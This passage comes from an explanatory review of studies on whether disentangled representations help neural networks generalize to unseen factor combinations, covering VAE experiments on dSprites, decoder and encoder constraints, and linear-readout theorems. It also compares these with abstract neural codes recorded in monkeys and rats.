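Locatello and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing a classifier's accuracy after 100 training examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency. The test used boosted decision trees, which compare one unit at a time with a threshold, so a code with one factor per unit should have suited them well. However, the efficiency ratio can be higher for a worse code. A code with 45% accuracy after 100 examples and 90% after 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.5, while one with 30% and 50% has an efficiency of 0.6. Locatello and colleagues also warn that few of their networks were well disentangled, so more disentangled ones might have shown a benefit.

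In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) got a more favourable result on a harder task. They built puzzles like those in some IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. In every row, one to three factors, such as the object's colour, stay constant, and the solver has to choose the picture that completes the last row from six candidates. They trained 360 networks of the β-VAE family on single pictures, then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each network's code.

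Solvers that received more disentangled codes were more accurate early in training, most clearly in the first 20,000 steps. By the end, after 100,000 steps, the disentanglement scores no longer predicted accuracy well, and the quality of the code's reconstructions predicted it better. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so "few samples" here means up to 640,000 puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), which trained networks on pairs of related images, repeated the experiment on 3D shapes and also found a benefit only at low sample sizes.

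The original β-VAE score and Kim and Mnih's replacement for it predicted early accuracy best, while MIG predicted it only weakly. Unlike MIG, those two scores can be perfect for a rotated code. The solvers may therefore have benefited from factors in separate directions, whether or not those directions were single units. Giving the same solvers a rotated copy of each code would show how much it matters that the directions are single units.

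### Squares that never appeared on the right

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs without images of certain factor combinations, then tested whether the networks could reconstruct those images. The table shows their tests on dSprites.

| Test | Images missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | one of 243 combinations of all five factors | every network succeeded |
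| Recombination to range | all squares in the right half of the picture | every network failed |
| Extrapolation | all shapes in the right half of the picture | every network failed |

Extrapolation requires positions the network has never encountered, so one would not expect separate factors to help. Recombination to range is the informative test. The training images included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so a system that represents shape and position separately should be able to handle a square on the right. The first test is easier because the training set contains many images very similar to the missing ones.

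The degree of disentanglement made no difference to success, but it changed the kind of errors. Entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the right place. More disentangled ones drew a clean shape in the right place, but substituted the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The same pattern held for coloured 3D shapes.

None of these networks was perfectly disentangled, so the researchers also trained an image decoder alone, with the true factor values as its code. Its average reconstruction error on the missing images was lower, but it still did not draw the squares. At least part of the problem therefore lies in the decoder.

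### Encoders that misplace new combinations

A year later, some of the same researchers examined the codes themselves in *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022). They trained networks to take two images and an instruction naming a property, such as "shape", and to draw the first image with that property copied from the second. This produced very disentangled codes, typically with DCI scores above 0.95 on the training images.

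The encoder nevertheless encoded right-hand squares incorrectly, placing them close to the codes of training images. The reconstructions usually showed the correct position but the wrong shape, often an ellipse. Shape and position were therefore separate only for the combinations in the training set, and for new combinations the network's representation of shape depended on position.

Two further experiments showed that the encoder's failure was not a side effect of learning to generate images. In the first, the team trained the encoder alone to output the true factor values. Its targets were therefore perfectly disentangled, but it still shifted unseen combinations towards familiar ones. In the second, they trained a full network on all the images, froze its image decoder and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing. The encoder again failed on those combinations.

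Networks trained on images of 3D scenes that never combined a warm-coloured floor with a cold-coloured wall still encoded and drew the missing scenes correctly. Floor and wall colours affect different pixels, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same ones. Montero and colleagues conclude that the networks learned which features go with each factor but not how factors combine to produce an image.

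### Images that add and images that do not

Simple arithmetic shows why separate pixels help. If one factor, a, and another, b, control different parts of the image f, the image is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. Then

f(a₂, b₂) = f(a₂, b₁) + f(a₁, b₂) − f(a₁, b₁).

The three images on the right side of the formula determine the fourth, so a network that has learned the additive rule can draw a warm floor with a cold wall without having seen an example of that combination. For shape and position, the same formula adds a square on the left to an ellipse on the right and subtracts an ellipse on the left, which does not give a picture of a square on the right.

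Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, found that image decoders make an error of this kind. Their network received the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a blurry spot and had to draw it. The training set included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate but no spots in the central area. In one version, two units carried the two coordinates, as in code A. In another, rows of units each responded to a small range of one coordinate. All versions largely failed in the central area.

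When the network had to draw a spot there, it drew several at once. Its output was close to the sum of two other outputs, one for the correct horizontal coordinate with the vertical coordinate averaged over the training data, and one with the roles reversed. In effect, the network had added up training images that shared either coordinate. A correct spot is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe, because it is bright only where the two cross. Horizontal and vertical movements changed the network's activity in orthogonal directions at the input, but later layers mixed them.

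The network generalized well from little data when Liang and colleagues changed its architecture or designed a special training set to force it to turn the separate coordinates into patterns in pixel space. This may explain why one network in the 2022 study by Montero and colleagues succeeded on a similar task, with circles missing from the middle of the picture. That network used a spatial broadcast decoder, which gives each pixel a copy of the code and the pixel's own coordinates. The network failed when the shape could be a square or a triangle and only one of them was missing from the middle.

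### Constraining the decoder instead of the code

These failures suggest restricting the map between codes and images. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) compares restricting an image decoder with restricting an encoder. It divides the code into slots, one group of units for each concept, such as a penguin or a desert, and assumes that an image is a sum of one function per slot, plus limited interactions between slots. If a learned decoder has this form and is correct on the combinations in the training set, it is also correct on new ones.

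Researchers can build this form into an image decoder, for example by using one network per slot and adding the outputs. A decoder is additive exactly when the effect of one slot on any pixel does not depend on another slot, and researchers can also penalize violations of this condition during training.

An encoder maps in the other direction, from pixels to slots, and its constraint is much harder to impose. Real images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, and the constraint applies only to changes within that region. Nobody has observed the part of it that contains new combinations. Brady and colleagues prove that if the number of pixels is at least the cube of the number of latent units, the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given point can take almost any values. With ten units this requires 1,000 pixels, and even a small 64 by 64 image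 has 4,096.

Experiments on photorealistic synthetic images agreed with the theory. Encoders trained from scratch usually did poorly on new combinations, and improving them required pretraining on much more data. Methods based on an image decoder did better on new combinations without extra data. One searches for the code whose decoded image matches the new image. Another uses the decoder to generate images of unseen combinations and trains the encoder on them.

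The guarantee covers new combinations of slots, but a slot may contain several properties of one object. A square's shape and position could share a slot, so the theorem does not ensure that the network can draw the square on the right. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested this harder case with held-out colours of one shape and held-out rotations of another, using models that divide a scene into objects.

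### What a transferable readout requires

Many vision systems classify images by applying a linear readout to a code, without reconstructing the image. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that such a readout needs little data if the code is additive, meaning that the activity for colour i and shape j is uᵢ + vⱼ. The activities for one colour with two shapes then give v₂ − v₁, which is the same for every colour. If each colour appears with two shapes, and each shape with two colours, in an overlapping chain, the observed activities determine all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations are enough. If each colour appeared only with its own shape, it would be impossible to separate the effects of colour and shape.

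Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result in the other direction, from generalization to the form of the code. It covers yes-or-no concepts and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on classification error. If the readouts classify every combination correctly, with the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on, then the code must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the directions for different concepts must be orthogonal. With ten concepts, and so 1,024 combinations, the theorem applies if the permitted sets are all sets of 513 combinations, or all sets made up of one combination and the ten that differ from it in a single concept.

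The requirement of equal probabilities is strict, and a code can generalize usefully without having exactly the form the theorem requires. In the distorted square with δ = 0.5, a decoder trained to read context in any three conditions classifies the fourth correctly, but with less confidence, because the fourth lies only a third as far from the threshold as the others. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of vision models trained on large image collections, partly have the form the theorem requires. Models that came closer to it also classified unseen combinations better.

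The theorem does not require one concept per unit, since codes A and B both meet its conditions. For a linear readout of a fixed code, the relevant property is therefore a strict form of the abstract format. The theorem also assumes that the encoder gives unseen combinations their correct codes, which the encoders in the 2022 study did not do.

### Familiar conditions and monkeys' mistakes

CCGP in the brain likewise tests generalization by the readout, not by the whole system. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the conditions they left out were new only to the decoder. The monkeys had experienced all eight many times, so the recordings cannot show how the brain would encode a truly new condition. They assume that generalization to conditions new to the decoder is a good proxy for generalization to truly new ones, and consider this reasonable if the new conditions are not too different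 from familiar ones.

They also propose a direct test in which an experimenter would introduce a new cue for each context and present it with three of that context's four conditions. If the brain's code for context keeps its geometry, the animal should connect the cue with the fourth condition the first time they appear together. The test would compare CCGP with the animal's behavior and would need many new situations within a recording session.

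The available evidence on behaviour comes from the monkeys' mistakes. Bernardi and colleagues compared correct and incorrect trials using 180 neurons from each area, in the 900-millisecond window that ends before visual signals arrive. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for context on error trials, with one standard deviation.

| Area | Drop in CCGP | Drop in ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
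| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

On error trials, CCGP dropped by a statistically significant amount in all three areas, while ordinary decoding did not do so in any. But in the two frontal areas the two drops were nearly the same size, and the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as noisy. The data therefore show that CCGP falls on error trials, but not that ordinary decoding stays the same, or that the format of the code matters more than the amount of information in it.

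The result is also a correlation. The code changed before the image appeared, so the mistake cannot have caused the change, but a lapse of attention could both disturb the code and make the monkey choose wrongly, even if the choice never depended on the code's geometry. Bernardi and colleagues note that a monkey could infer the correct responses without an abstract code for context, by memorising a large table of possible trial sequences.

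Later recordings strengthen the association but do not establish its cause. In the epilepsy patients studied by Courellis and colleagues, abstract codes appeared once the patients could make the necessary inferences. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* analysed recordings from rats learning to alternate between the arms of a maze over eight sessions. The error of linear readouts of the rats' position and velocity fell with learning and accounted for about half of the variation in performance between sessions (R² = 0.48 in hippocampal area CA1 and 0.51 in the prefrontal cortex). However, practice alone could improve both measures, and the readout error does not test generalization to left-out conditions.

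All of these studies recorded neurons without altering their activity. A causal test would rotate the coding direction for context in some conditions only, keep context just as decodable within each condition, and check whether the animal's inferences get worse. Artificial networks allow closer control, but Johnston and Fusi made codes more abstract by adding training tasks, which changed more than the geometry. Their comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of geometry either.

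### Readers with many connections and readers with few

The value of each property depends on what reads the code. A linear decoder connected to every neuron reads codes A and B equally well. If it starts with all weights at zero and learns by plain gradient descent, it also learns equally fast from both.

A reader with few connections benefits when each neuron carries one factor. Suppose that 100 neurons encode ten independent factors of equal variance, without noise. If each neuron carries one factor, one well-chosen connection is enough to read any factor perfectly. If a random rotation has spread the factors over all the neurons, a reader with five connections receives five mixtures of ten unknowns, and its best linear estimates account for half of the factors' variance on average. It needs ten connections to recover any factor exactly, and would need more if the neurons were noisy. The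 reduction in connections is the same for familiar and unfamiliar combinations of factors.

People inspecting a network, like a readout with few connections, usually use only one or two units at a time. Montero and colleagues (2022) plotted the units that matched shape and position against each other and could see that the encoder had put the unseen squares among other shapes. Disentanglement did not prevent this error, but it made the error easier to locate, since in a rotated code they would first have had to find the directions for shape and position.
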